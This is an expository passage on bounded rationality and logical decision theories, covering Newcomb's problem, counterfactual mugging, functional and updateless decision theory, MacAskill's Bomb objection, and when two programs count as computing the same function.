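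In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses saving for retirement to illustrate the regress of deciding how to decide. The basic problem, D0, is how much to save. A larger problem, D1, also includes choosing how to work out the amount. D2 adds choosing how to make that choice, and so on without end. In *embedded self justification or something like that*, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a parable of what may happen to an agent that keeps moving to higher-level problems. The agent finds a faster procedure for making decisions, then a better procedure for finding procedures, and continues in this way until a fast and stupid predator eats it.

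In practice a program avoids this fate if its top level is cheap and fixed. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program that refines a medical result while a patient waits. Suppose that after t seconds the result has quality 1 − e^(−kt), and that every second of delay costs c. The program should stop when another moment of work adds only as much as it costs, which happens at

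t = ln(k/c)/k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If c, the penalty for delay, doubles, the time falls to 2.23 seconds and the value to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese include 0.01 seconds for solving the formula itself. The program spends this time only once, and the amount is the same however long the underlying problem takes.

The program can also plan how to solve the problem before it starts. It should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of work. Suppose a job takes 100/(1 + m) seconds after m seconds of planning. The total time is shortest with 9 seconds of planning, which leaves 10 seconds of work, for a total of 19 seconds instead of the 100 it would take without planning. With 30 seconds of planning, the work would take just over 3 seconds, but the total would rise to about 33.

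The weakness of a fixed formula is that somebody has to supply k and c. In the medical example, an agent that assumes k = 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2 still gets a net value of 0.47 out of a possible 0.48. If the true figure is 0.05, it thinks for about twice as long as it should and loses nearly all of the 0.02 it could have gained. Rough estimates can therefore be good enough, but not when thinking is barely worthwhile.

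A designer can have a program learn a rule from practice instead of deriving one. *Learning to select computations* (2017) does this for the metalevel decision process. The learned rule came close to the optimal policy in three kinds of problem and did better than looking one step ahead. The learning takes a lot of computation, but it happens before the agent has to act. Bounded optimality stops the regress in the same way, because the designer optimises the whole program in advance.

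None of these methods lets an agent justify everything it does. nostalgebraist uses "boundary" for the procedures that an agent relies on without having tested them against alternatives. A business may review its projects, and even its reviews, but it has to stop somewhere, and whatever it does at that level goes unexamined. Optimisation in advance puts the designer's methods in the boundary instead. nostalgebraist doubts that this helps if the agent is at least as capable as its designer, since the agent could carry out any assessment of itself that the designer could. A commenter on the post replies that each further level usually brings less improvement and takes more resources. That is a sensible reason to stop, though the commenter admits that it rests on experience, not proof.

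### Can rational thinking lead to an irrational act?

Some theorists have tried to follow the regress to its end. Thorstad discusses work by Barton Lipman, who shows that the sequence of ever larger problems can converge to a limit that contains every option the agent has, including every way of deliberating. The agent should take the best option in that limit. Philippe Mongin instead looks for a level beyond which all rational deliberation leads to the same act. Thorstad objects that as these problems grow, they look less and less like any that a person with limited time faces. A solution also may not exist. One of Mongin's results is that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the world is like, which would make deliberation pointless.

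Jon Elster argues that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and settle for what is good enough. Thorstad agrees that it should stop, but he does not agree that this solves the problem. An agent that acts without further thought has no guarantee that the result will be good enough, and setting the standard for "good enough" can take deliberation too.

These proposals often rely on the principle that an act is rational if it results from an appropriate way of deciding. Thorstad traces this principle to Herbert Simon, who began the study of bounded rationality. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast, and books the first one that qualifies. She may miss a much better room at $100 because it is six miles away. On Simon's principle, her booking is still rational if her way of choosing was appropriate.

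Thorstad rejects the principle because it requires the same verdict on the act, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate. In a well-known puzzle he considers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Experiments suggest that they are aware of the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less confident than they do with similar puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer. A sensible policy for checking quick answers will miss some mistakes, because checking everything takes too much time and effort. Their choice of how to think may therefore have been rational, even though their reasoning and their answer were not.

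Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, by asking whether the agent did the best thing available at that level. The traveller's method can be the best way to choose a room even though the room it picks is not the best one to book. On this view, we can judge whether an act was rational without first settling how the agent should have decided, or how it should have chosen a way to decide.

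Thorstad also argues from blame. A mother with urgent short-term worries borrows too much, cannot repay the loan, and loses the family's home. He thinks her family can blame her even if she divided her attention rationally, and concludes that she acted irrationally. This argument is less convincing than the puzzle, because her family may blame her for the harm she caused without thinking her irrational. People who get the puzzle wrong usually withdraw their answer when they see the mistake, rather than defend it by saying that checking would have taken too long.

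## What does it mean to choose what your program outputs?

If Thorstad is right, a good way of deciding can sometimes lead to an irrational act. This might happen because the agent lacks time, or because someone predicts what the agent will do and pays it in advance. In the second case, the agent may do better with a program that outputs what looks like the worse act. In *logical decision theory*, a family of theories that took shape mostly after 2009, the agent chooses as if it fixed its program's output wherever anything computes that output, including inside a predictor's model of the agent.

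### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in B if she predicts that the agent will take only B, and leaves B empty otherwise. She has gone by the time the agent chooses.

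To calculate expected utility, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given each act. *Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so these are the probabilities the agent would assign if it learned that it had performed the act. Taking only B has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only B and usually gets $1,000,000.

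*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is higher whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the evidential agent maximises E(V | Act = a) and the causal agent maximises E(V | do(Act = a)), where V is the payoff. The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and recalculates only what that variable causes. In both formulas the agent chooses an act, which serves as evidence about the prediction in the first and as a cause of later events in the second. Neither formula has a term for the program that produces the act, although the predictor based her prediction on how the agent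 decides.

Evidential agents do worse in a problem set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion there makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The causal agent smokes. The evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, and so it gives up $1,000 without lowering its risk of cancer. Some versions of evidential decision theory recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

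Nozick asked anyone who would take one box to explain how the two problems differ. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) answers with an argument that a causal theorist can accept. Before the prediction, a causal agent would bind itself to take only box B, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. It would never bind itself to avoid smoking, since this would not affect the lesion. The problems differ because the predictor's behaviour, unlike the lesion's effects, depends on how the agent decides.

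### The world as a program that calls the agent

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program with access to its own source code S and a string of bits X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The program has to output a string Y. "Run S" doesn't answer how it should choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

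Dai asks what would follow if S, on input X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X would then receive Y. Someone who knew the rest of that program could trace how this changes the way it runs. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y.

The *logical consequences* of Y are a wider class. Suppose another program never calls S but calls S′, which is written differently but always returns the same output as S. The choice of Y also determines what the calling program receives. The connection can be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

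Dai then treats the physical universe as a program P that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent's preferences about the world become preferences about how P runs. When the agent receives X, it works out how P would run given each possible output, then returns the output that leads to the run it most prefers. An agent that is unsure which program describes its world can have preferences about how several programs run, for example by assigning a probability to each program and a utility to each way it could run.

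The construction leaves two large problems open. An agent cannot know every logical consequence of its output, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities. Someone must also translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about how programs run.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai applies the construction to a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money. In simplified form, Dai's program for this world is:

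```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads and S("heads") is "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin is tails and Predict(S, "heads") is "pay":
        balance = balance + 10,000
```

The output S("heads") matters in both runs of P. After heads, it determines whether the agent hands over the money, and after tails, it determines what Omega predicts. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are as follows.

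| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dai's agent therefore pays. If the predictor is right with probability q, paying averages 50 + 5,000q and refusing averages 5,100 − 5,000q, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

Causal and evidential agents normally refuse to pay, because once they have seen heads, they give tails a probability of zero and paying only loses them $100. Both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference article on Dai's theory, the evidential agent agrees at any time before it sees the coin, but the causal agent agrees only before Omega copies it for the simulation, because a later promise cannot affect the copy. Either agent might still pay after heads if it thought it could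 be the simulated copy.

Dai's agent never sets the probability of tails to zero. It keeps its preferences over both runs and considers what its output does in each, which is why people call the theory *updateless*. Dai shows that an agent that does not update its beliefs can still behave exactly as if it had learned. Suppose the agent watches balls being drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and has to state the probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Its output after one red ball affects only the runs in which the first ball was red. In those runs four of the remaining nine balls are red, so its best output is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. The two kinds of agent differ only when an output also matters in runs where the agent never receives that input, as when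 the coin lands tails and Omega predicts what the agent would have answered to "heads".

### From single outputs to whole policies

In Dai's first version, an agent chooses each output separately, which can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

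Copy 1 must consider what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it would imply S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B would imply S(2) = B, and both choices are worth nothing. If it would imply S(2) = B, then by symmetry both choices are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

Dai's solution is to choose a policy. The program sets its input aside, evaluates every complete rule from inputs to outputs, and only then looks up what the best rule gives for the input it has received. In symbols, the first version returns

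argmax E(U | S(X) = Y), where Y ranges over outputs,

and the revised version finds

π* = argmax E(U | S = π), where π ranges over policies,

and returns π*(X). With two copies and two options there are four policies. The two that give the copies different answers are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies break the tie in the same way, for instance by taking the first such policy on the list, so they adopt the same policy and get the money.

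The first version can also settle on a poor result when a better one is available. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects it would have chosen $10 in the other case will choose $10 in this one too. An agent that compares policies sees that "always choose $20" is the best one.

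*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) names policy selection as one of two recent insights in decision theory. The other is logical counterfactuals, statements of what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. An agent using policy selection, like Russell and Subramanian's designer, looks for the best policy on average over the situations that may arise. But their designer works within the limits of a machine, whereas Dai describes his algorithm as a brute-force search and ignores how much computation it needs. In the game with twenty lamps, a program that only has to choose between "even" and "odd" at the bell would have to compare 2^1,048,576 policies.

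### Timeless decision theory

Dai wrote his post partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published his own theory, which had similar aims. Yudkowsky then posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows their exact starting states but not the product. If she sees 56,088 on Mars, she will expect 56,088 on Venus, because both displays depend on the same product. But a standard causal graph implies that, since she already knows the starting states, seeing one display should tell her nothing about the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the computation, with an arrow to each display.

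In *timeless decision theory*, the agent's own decision is a node of this kind. For each possible act, the agent works out what the world would be like if its computation returned that act, then returns the act with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's simulation of the agent both depend on that node. If its value is "only box B", the simulation takes only box B, the predictor fills B, and the agent collects the million.

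Yudkowsky also argues that causal agents can misjudge the results of their own acts. Suppose the predictor has filled box B for 63 of 100 people. A causal agent that has not yet worked out its decision might therefore put the chance of a full box at 63 per cent. It can also press a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 at five for one that B is full. The bet seems to have an expected profit of 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor leaves B empty for people who take both boxes, so the agent loses its $100. It can avoid this mistake only if it knows its decision before making it.

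### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares later developed these ideas into *functional decision theory*. Their rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where a ranges over acts.

Here P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies. The causal agent uses "do" to set its act, while the functional agent uses it to set the output of its decision procedure. The functional agent's rule refers to itself, but Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is harmless. The agent can have a variable for its output without knowing what the output is.

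A causal agent's graph of Newcomb's problem has one arrow from the agent's predisposition to its act and another from the predisposition to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Setting the act cuts its link to the predisposition, so the prediction doesn't change. The functional agent's graph replaces the predisposition with the decision procedure, and the agent sets that node, so the act and the prediction change together. The expected value is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Even if a functional agent is almost certain that it will take one box and that B is full, it has no reason to take both, because if its procedure returned "both", box B would probably be empty.

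This reasoning works only if the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a predictor who predicts from eye colour alone, knowing that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed functional agent would take both boxes too, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the agent decides.

A causal agent that observes x treats x as settled and calculates from there, whereas a functional agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, the one for input x. In the philosopher Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. The functional agent leaves A behind even though it can see the million in B.

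| Problem | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, box B opaque | One box | Both | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes |
| Newcomb, two full transparent boxes | Both | Both | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Hitchhiker, after the rescue | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Termite letter | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

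The hitchhiker problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver will take a dying traveller out of the desert if she believes that the traveller will pay her $1,000 in town. She can tell honest promises from lies 99 per cent of the time, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Travellers who follow causal or evidential decision theory would keep their money once in town, so the driver usually leaves them behind. If she misjudges honest travellers and liars equally often, travellers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and travellers who would keep their money lose $990,000.

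In the termite problem, an honest and accurate predictor knows whether a house has termites. Termites would cost the owner $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. For an owner who receives the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound, so the evidential agent pays. But an owner's willingness to pay affects only whether she gets a letter. If one house in ten has termites and the predictor never errs, owners who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and owners who would refuse lose $100,000.

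Levinstein and Soares also argue that the causal agent can knowingly choose a worse result. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a person in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She gets nothing if she meets him in Damascus or Aleppo, and $1,000 if she avoids him in either city. She can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, so meeting Death there is worth $500 and avoiding him there is worth −$1. Wherever Death has already decided to go, she would do better in either city than on the mountain. The causal agent therefore chooses a city and gets nothing, while the functional agent climbs the mountain and gets $500.

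In another version, which Levinstein and Soares take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, she can pay $1 to choose her city by flipping a coin that Death cannot predict. This would raise her chance of survival from zero to one half. The causal agent won't pay, because whatever she believes about where Death is, one of the two cities seems to offer at least an even chance of survival without paying. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. That reply is harder to make here, since Death rewards nobody for buying the coin, and it helps only by making her less predictable.

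Dai and Yudkowsky disagree about how an agent should work out what follows from an output. Dai's agent conditions on the output, much as an evidential agent does with an act. The timeless and functional agents instead alter a graph, as a causal agent does. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Soares recalls that Dai does not endorse the graph method. In the 2017 version of functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent chooses among acts, but they say in a note that they prefer a version in which it chooses among policies. In every version, the agent has to evaluate outputs that its program will not give, and nobody has a complete account of how to do that.

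### The Bomb

The best-known objection is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and taking it will burn the agent to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

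Functional decision theory recommends Left. An agent whose program outputs Left will find a bomb there once in 10^24 cases and otherwise save $100. This program does better on average, unless dying is worse for the agent than losing 10^26 dollars. But the agent can see the bomb, so it is certain that taking Left means burning to death to save $100. MacAskill concludes that the theory violates a principle he calls *guaranteed payoffs*, under which an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one.

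Defenders start from the link between the agent and the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares the predictor to someone who expects a calculator to show 76 for 34 + 42. That person's answer and the calculator's depend on the same function, so they cannot differ unless one of them is an error. If the agent's program outputs Left, the simulation almost certainly did too, and there is no bomb, so such agents almost never end up in MacAskill's situation. Some defenders add that an agent who sees the bomb must have a program that outputs Right, so it has no decision left to make.

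That last reply would work against a perfect predictor, but MacAskill's predictor can be wrong. An agent whose program outputs Left could face the bomb, however rarely, and the theory then requires it to burn. The reply about averages is stronger, but it assumes that an agent should care how well its program does in cases it can see are not its own, an assumption that a critic of the theory rejects.

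The recommendation also depends on what the agent saw in the predictor's simulation. The boxes are open, so a policy can give one answer when Left contains a bomb and another when it doesn't. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, then a program that outputs Left at the sight of a bomb keeps the bomb out of the box, and the theory recommends taking Left and burning in the rare case that the predictor errs. If she simulated the agent looking at two empty boxes, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. This policy saves the $100 almost every time and never kills the agent. The objection therefore applies only if the simulated agent saw what the real one sees, which is the natural reading of the story.

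### Is the best program made of rational acts?

Many philosophers accept that an agent can be better off with a program that takes one box, but deny that this makes taking one box rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, argues that when the boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more. He accepts that most people who choose rationally leave with $1,000, while almost all of those who irrationally take one box leave with a million. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

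This is Thorstad's separation of levels in a different setting. It may be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, and someone who acts on it can still be glad to have it. On this view, a causal theorist can recommend installing a one-boxing program and still say that its output is a mistake each time it runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments against this separation. They argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself in advance, it must also be rational to act as if one had, without the trouble and expense of binding oneself. They also think that a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something, whereas an evidential agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. They rely most on the argument that functional agents get more of what they want, and that anyone would be pleased to hear that their daughter was one. These arguments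 don't persuade philosophers who accept, as Simon Burgess and James Joyce do, that rational choices can be inconsistent over time. Such philosophers can agree that the daughter is lucky to have her disposition and still think that some of her acts are irrational.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, traces the disagreement to two ways of building a theory. One is to begin with principles that seem obvious, such as choosing what is best now, and accept whatever follows. The other is to work out which ways of deciding reliably produce what people value, given what they believe. Greene takes the second approach and proposes *inceptive maximization*, on which an agent follows the plan that had the highest expected value at the start, before any prediction. He presents it as completing a project begun by the philosopher David Gauthier, who, like Edward McClennen, had rejected the idea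 that a rational agent always takes the act that looks best at the time. Both approaches have uncomfortable consequences. An agent that always does what is best now will probably die in Parfit's desert, and one that keeps to the best plan may have to burn in MacAskill's box.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the whole subject as cooperation with one's past self. This doesn't change the recommendations but makes them less strange, since people often think they should keep a commitment after the reason for making it has gone. It also narrows the dispute, because a causal theorist could agree that the agent has a reason to pay the driver and deny only that the reason belongs to decision theory.

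Plans and commitments are enough when the agent could have chosen a plan before the prediction, because that choice would have caused the predictor to act differently. When there was no such time, we need to consider the agent's program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an agent plays against a psychological twin in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other player gets nothing. If the twins came to reason alike by coincidence, on opposite sides of the universe, no promise by one could ever have influenced the other. A causal planner would therefore defect even if it chose its plan at the very beginning. The functional agent cooperates, because the same procedure produces both choices.

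Agents that follow logical decision theory do not always do best either. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2009 summary describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player submits a program to play against timeless agents that know its source code. Each side gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other side gets 0. Each timeless agent thinks it equally likely that its opponent is the submitted program or another timeless agent. If the submitted program is causal, the timeless agents expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. The causal program defects and gets 6, whereas a timeless program would get 5, so a timeless designer would submit a causal program.

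Yudkowsky replied that his claims cover only problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides, and here it also depends on the algorithm behind the decision. He added that the timeless agents might defect against any causal program to discourage people from submitting one. Whether they should depends on which side settles its policy first, and he described that as an open problem.

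## When do two systems run the same program, and when is the policy enough?

A theorist can describe an agent's policy and leave out its program if payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, as in the problems Yudkowsky's claims cover. This holds even when the problem includes a predictor.

### The case for stopping at the policy

Suppose two programs implement the same policy f on the same machine, and each faces the same environment. The starting state is the same, so the first percept is too. Both programs then output the same action, because f gives only one action for that percept. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state and percept are also the same. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two histories are identical and have the same utility. If chance plays a part, the argument applies to each possible sequence of random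 outcomes, so the average utilities are equal.

The proof still works if the environment contains a predictor who knows the policy f. The next state may then depend on all of f, including what f would output for percepts that never arrive, but both programs have the same f. Two programs that would both take one box in Newcomb's problem therefore do equally well on average, even if they compute that choice differently.

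A theorist who already knows how the payoffs depend on the policy can therefore ignore the program. But an agent that has to work this out for itself must recognise which other things in the world compute the same outputs as it does.

### Where the proof breaks

When outputs arrive late, the proof's assumption that the two programs have the same policy fails. For example, on a machine that searches the table row by row, the table and the tally from the game with twenty lamps have different policies, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

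When someone reads the code, the next state depends on the code as well as on the state, the action and the policy. Suppose an examiner pays for correct answers only if the program is shorter than 1,000 bytes. The examiner will pay for the tally's answers but not for those of the much longer table, even on a machine where their outputs never differ.

Editing a program's code may stop it from implementing f. Changing one stored answer in the table makes it wrong for a single string of lamps, while changing the tally's starting bit from "even" to "odd" makes it wrong for every string. The two programs had the same policy before these one-bit edits, but not afterwards.

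### Acts, decisions and algorithms

Yudkowsky classifies problems by their mechanism, meaning the procedure that determines what each agent receives. In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism refers to nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also refer to what the agent will decide in a choice it actually faces at some point. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, since its mechanism uses the agent's decision once when the predictor fills box B and again when the agent takes the boxes. In other problems, the mechanism refers to the algorithm that produces the decision.

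Chance doesn't affect whether a problem is decision-determined. If the predictor fills box B for one-boxers only 90 per cent of the time, the problem still qualifies. Past results aren't enough to show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who chose vaccine B was ill for a month. The payoffs seem to depend only on the choice, but vaccine B might make people with a certain gene ill for only a day, and nobody who tried it had that gene.

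By this test, Nozick's original problem is not decision-determined. In a footnote, Nozick has the predictor leave box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who takes only box B after reflection. Yudkowsky drops this rule and assumes the predictor can also foresee coin flips.

He then describes an agent, Gloria, who knows the mechanism of any decision-determined problem, works out the expected payoff of each decision, and makes the best one. No other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems. A causal agent does equally well if the problem is action-determined, for example if the driver in Parfit's desert judges travellers only by their past conduct. But if a blush reveals even a little about what the traveller will do, the problem is no longer action-determined.

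Yudkowsky argues that the causal calculation is then wrong, however slight the influence. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.01 per cent of the time, Gloria expects $500,100 from taking one box and $500,900 from taking both, so she takes both, as a causal agent would. She would switch only if the predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05 per cent. But she values the extra box at $800, while the causal agent values it at $1,000, and an error like the causal agent's could change a decision about how much to spend.

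### Unfair problems and ordinary ones

Yudkowsky sets algorithm-dependent problems aside, and he uses an example to show why. A superintelligence offers an agent a choice between $1,000 in box A and $2,000 in box B, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. It can read the agent's thoughts, so taking box A to save her doesn't count. An agent that can rewrite its code should add an exception for this case, and Yudkowsky would think less of an algorithm that refused to. But he denies that the example shows alphabetical choice to be more rational than maximising utility. He calls a problem fair only if doing badly in it reflects badly on the agent's rationality.

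Causal theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where they think the predictor rewards irrationality. The two cases differ in how they treat agents that reach the same decision. If we ignore Nozick's footnote, Newcomb's predictor pays an alphabetical chooser and a utility maximiser the same amount if both take one box. This difference doesn't prove that taking one box is rational.

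Ordinary problems can be unfair in Yudkowsky's sense. Computing uses electricity, and Halpern and Pass's decision-makers lose utility when they choose a more complex machine. Criminal courts often punish a planned killing more severely than an impulsive one. Yudkowsky also notes that the mechanism of a decision-determined problem cannot depend on when the agent decides. Strictly, this excludes every problem in which thinking longer lowers the payoff, unless a late decision counts as a different decision.

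Even the hitchhiker problem, his main example from real life, doesn't fully qualify. He accepts that how readily people blush may depend on how they reason, and that some people wrongly believe themselves trustworthy. A traveller might do best with an algorithm that made him sincerely expect to pay but then keep his money. We can reasonably ignore such effects when comparing how well agents choose between decisions, but a designer choosing the algorithm has to consider them.

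The class of fair problems is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their functional agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet Fiona always loses, while a causal agent may win. They consider this unfair to Fiona, and would compare her result with the causal agent's in a game that punishes acting like the causal agent. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that doing best in a class of problems that nobody can define is weak support for a theory.

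Abram Demski, a researcher on these theories, replies in the comments that the class can be defined for game trees with a single player. A tree shows every point where the player moves, which of these points she cannot tell apart, and the payoff at the end of each path. It contains nothing about how the player reasons, so no tree can describe an unfair problem. The game that punishes acting like Fiona becomes two trees. In the causal agent's tree, the copy's act is a fixed fact. In Fiona's tree, it is another of her own moves, so every policy loses. To know which tree applies, we must first decide whether the copy and the player run the same program.

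### Three grades of sameness

By the strictest standard, two programs are the same only if their text matches character for character. A computer can check this quickly, and some programs written for games cooperate only with an opponent whose text is identical to theirs. But if someone adds a comment to one of two identical copies of the tally program, the copies no longer meet this standard, even though the machine ignores comments.

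A looser standard is *provable equivalence*, which requires a proof, in some chosen formal system, that the two programs always give the same output. For example, the tally is provably equivalent to a program that counts the lamps that are on and, at the bell, checks whether the total is divisible by two. Before the first lamp, the tally's bit is "even" and the count is zero. Each lamp that is on flips the bit and changes the count from even to odd or back, so the two programs agree for any number of lamps.

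The loosest standard requires only that two programs give the same output on every input, even if no one can prove that they do. Let program Z return 0 for every whole number. Let program G return 1 if the number it receives encodes a proof that 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and 0 otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, so G and Z always agree. But the axioms cannot prove this agreement, because that would amount to proving their own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows is impossible for consistent axioms of this kind.

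No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they meet this last standard. A checker C that could always tell whether a program returns 0 on every input cannot exist, for the same reason as the general-purpose predictor that Hadzilacos ruled out. A program R could run C on its own code, then return 1 on every input if C answers yes and 0 if C answers no, so C would be wrong about R. A method for comparing any two programs could do C's job by comparing each program with Z, so it cannot exist either.

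This is a case of *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't. Then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof is like the one above, except that R behaves like a program without the property if the checker returns yes, and like a program with it if the checker returns no.

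The theorem does not rule out success in particular cases. For twenty lamps, one can run both programs on all 1,048,576 strings. For a hundred lamps, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion strings per second, but the proof about flipping the bit is only a few lines long.

Functional decision theory needs a broader test than identical text, because a predictor's model of the agent may be written differently from the agent's own program. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats all implementations of the same function as having identical results, even in hypothetical cases. An agent can easily apply this rule to an exact copy of its own program. If the other program is written differently, the agent may have to rely on a proof or an estimate, and it may fail to recognise that both programs compute the same function.

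### Does physics fix what a system computes?

All three standards assume that we know which program each physical system runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not, so for 2 + 2 it displays −4 instead of 4. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

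MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. If he is right, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols, and so does the recommendation to take one box.

The choice of reading makes little difference for these two calculators, because anyone who knows the rule about the sign can work out one display from the other. Similarly, if the predictor's model outputs "two" whenever the agent would take one box, and the predictor knows to reverse the answer, she will fill box B in exactly the same cases as before. Wei Dai's notion of logical consequences covers this case, since it includes programs whose outputs are related but not identical to the agent's.

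MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation match a system's physical states with the steps of a program, and the same system may match many programs. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its decision. One could accept only matches that someone can specify before the run and that also hold for inputs the system hasn't received. This rule excludes a list of matches drawn up after the run, which could not predict anything new, but it doesn't settle how complicated an acceptable match may be.

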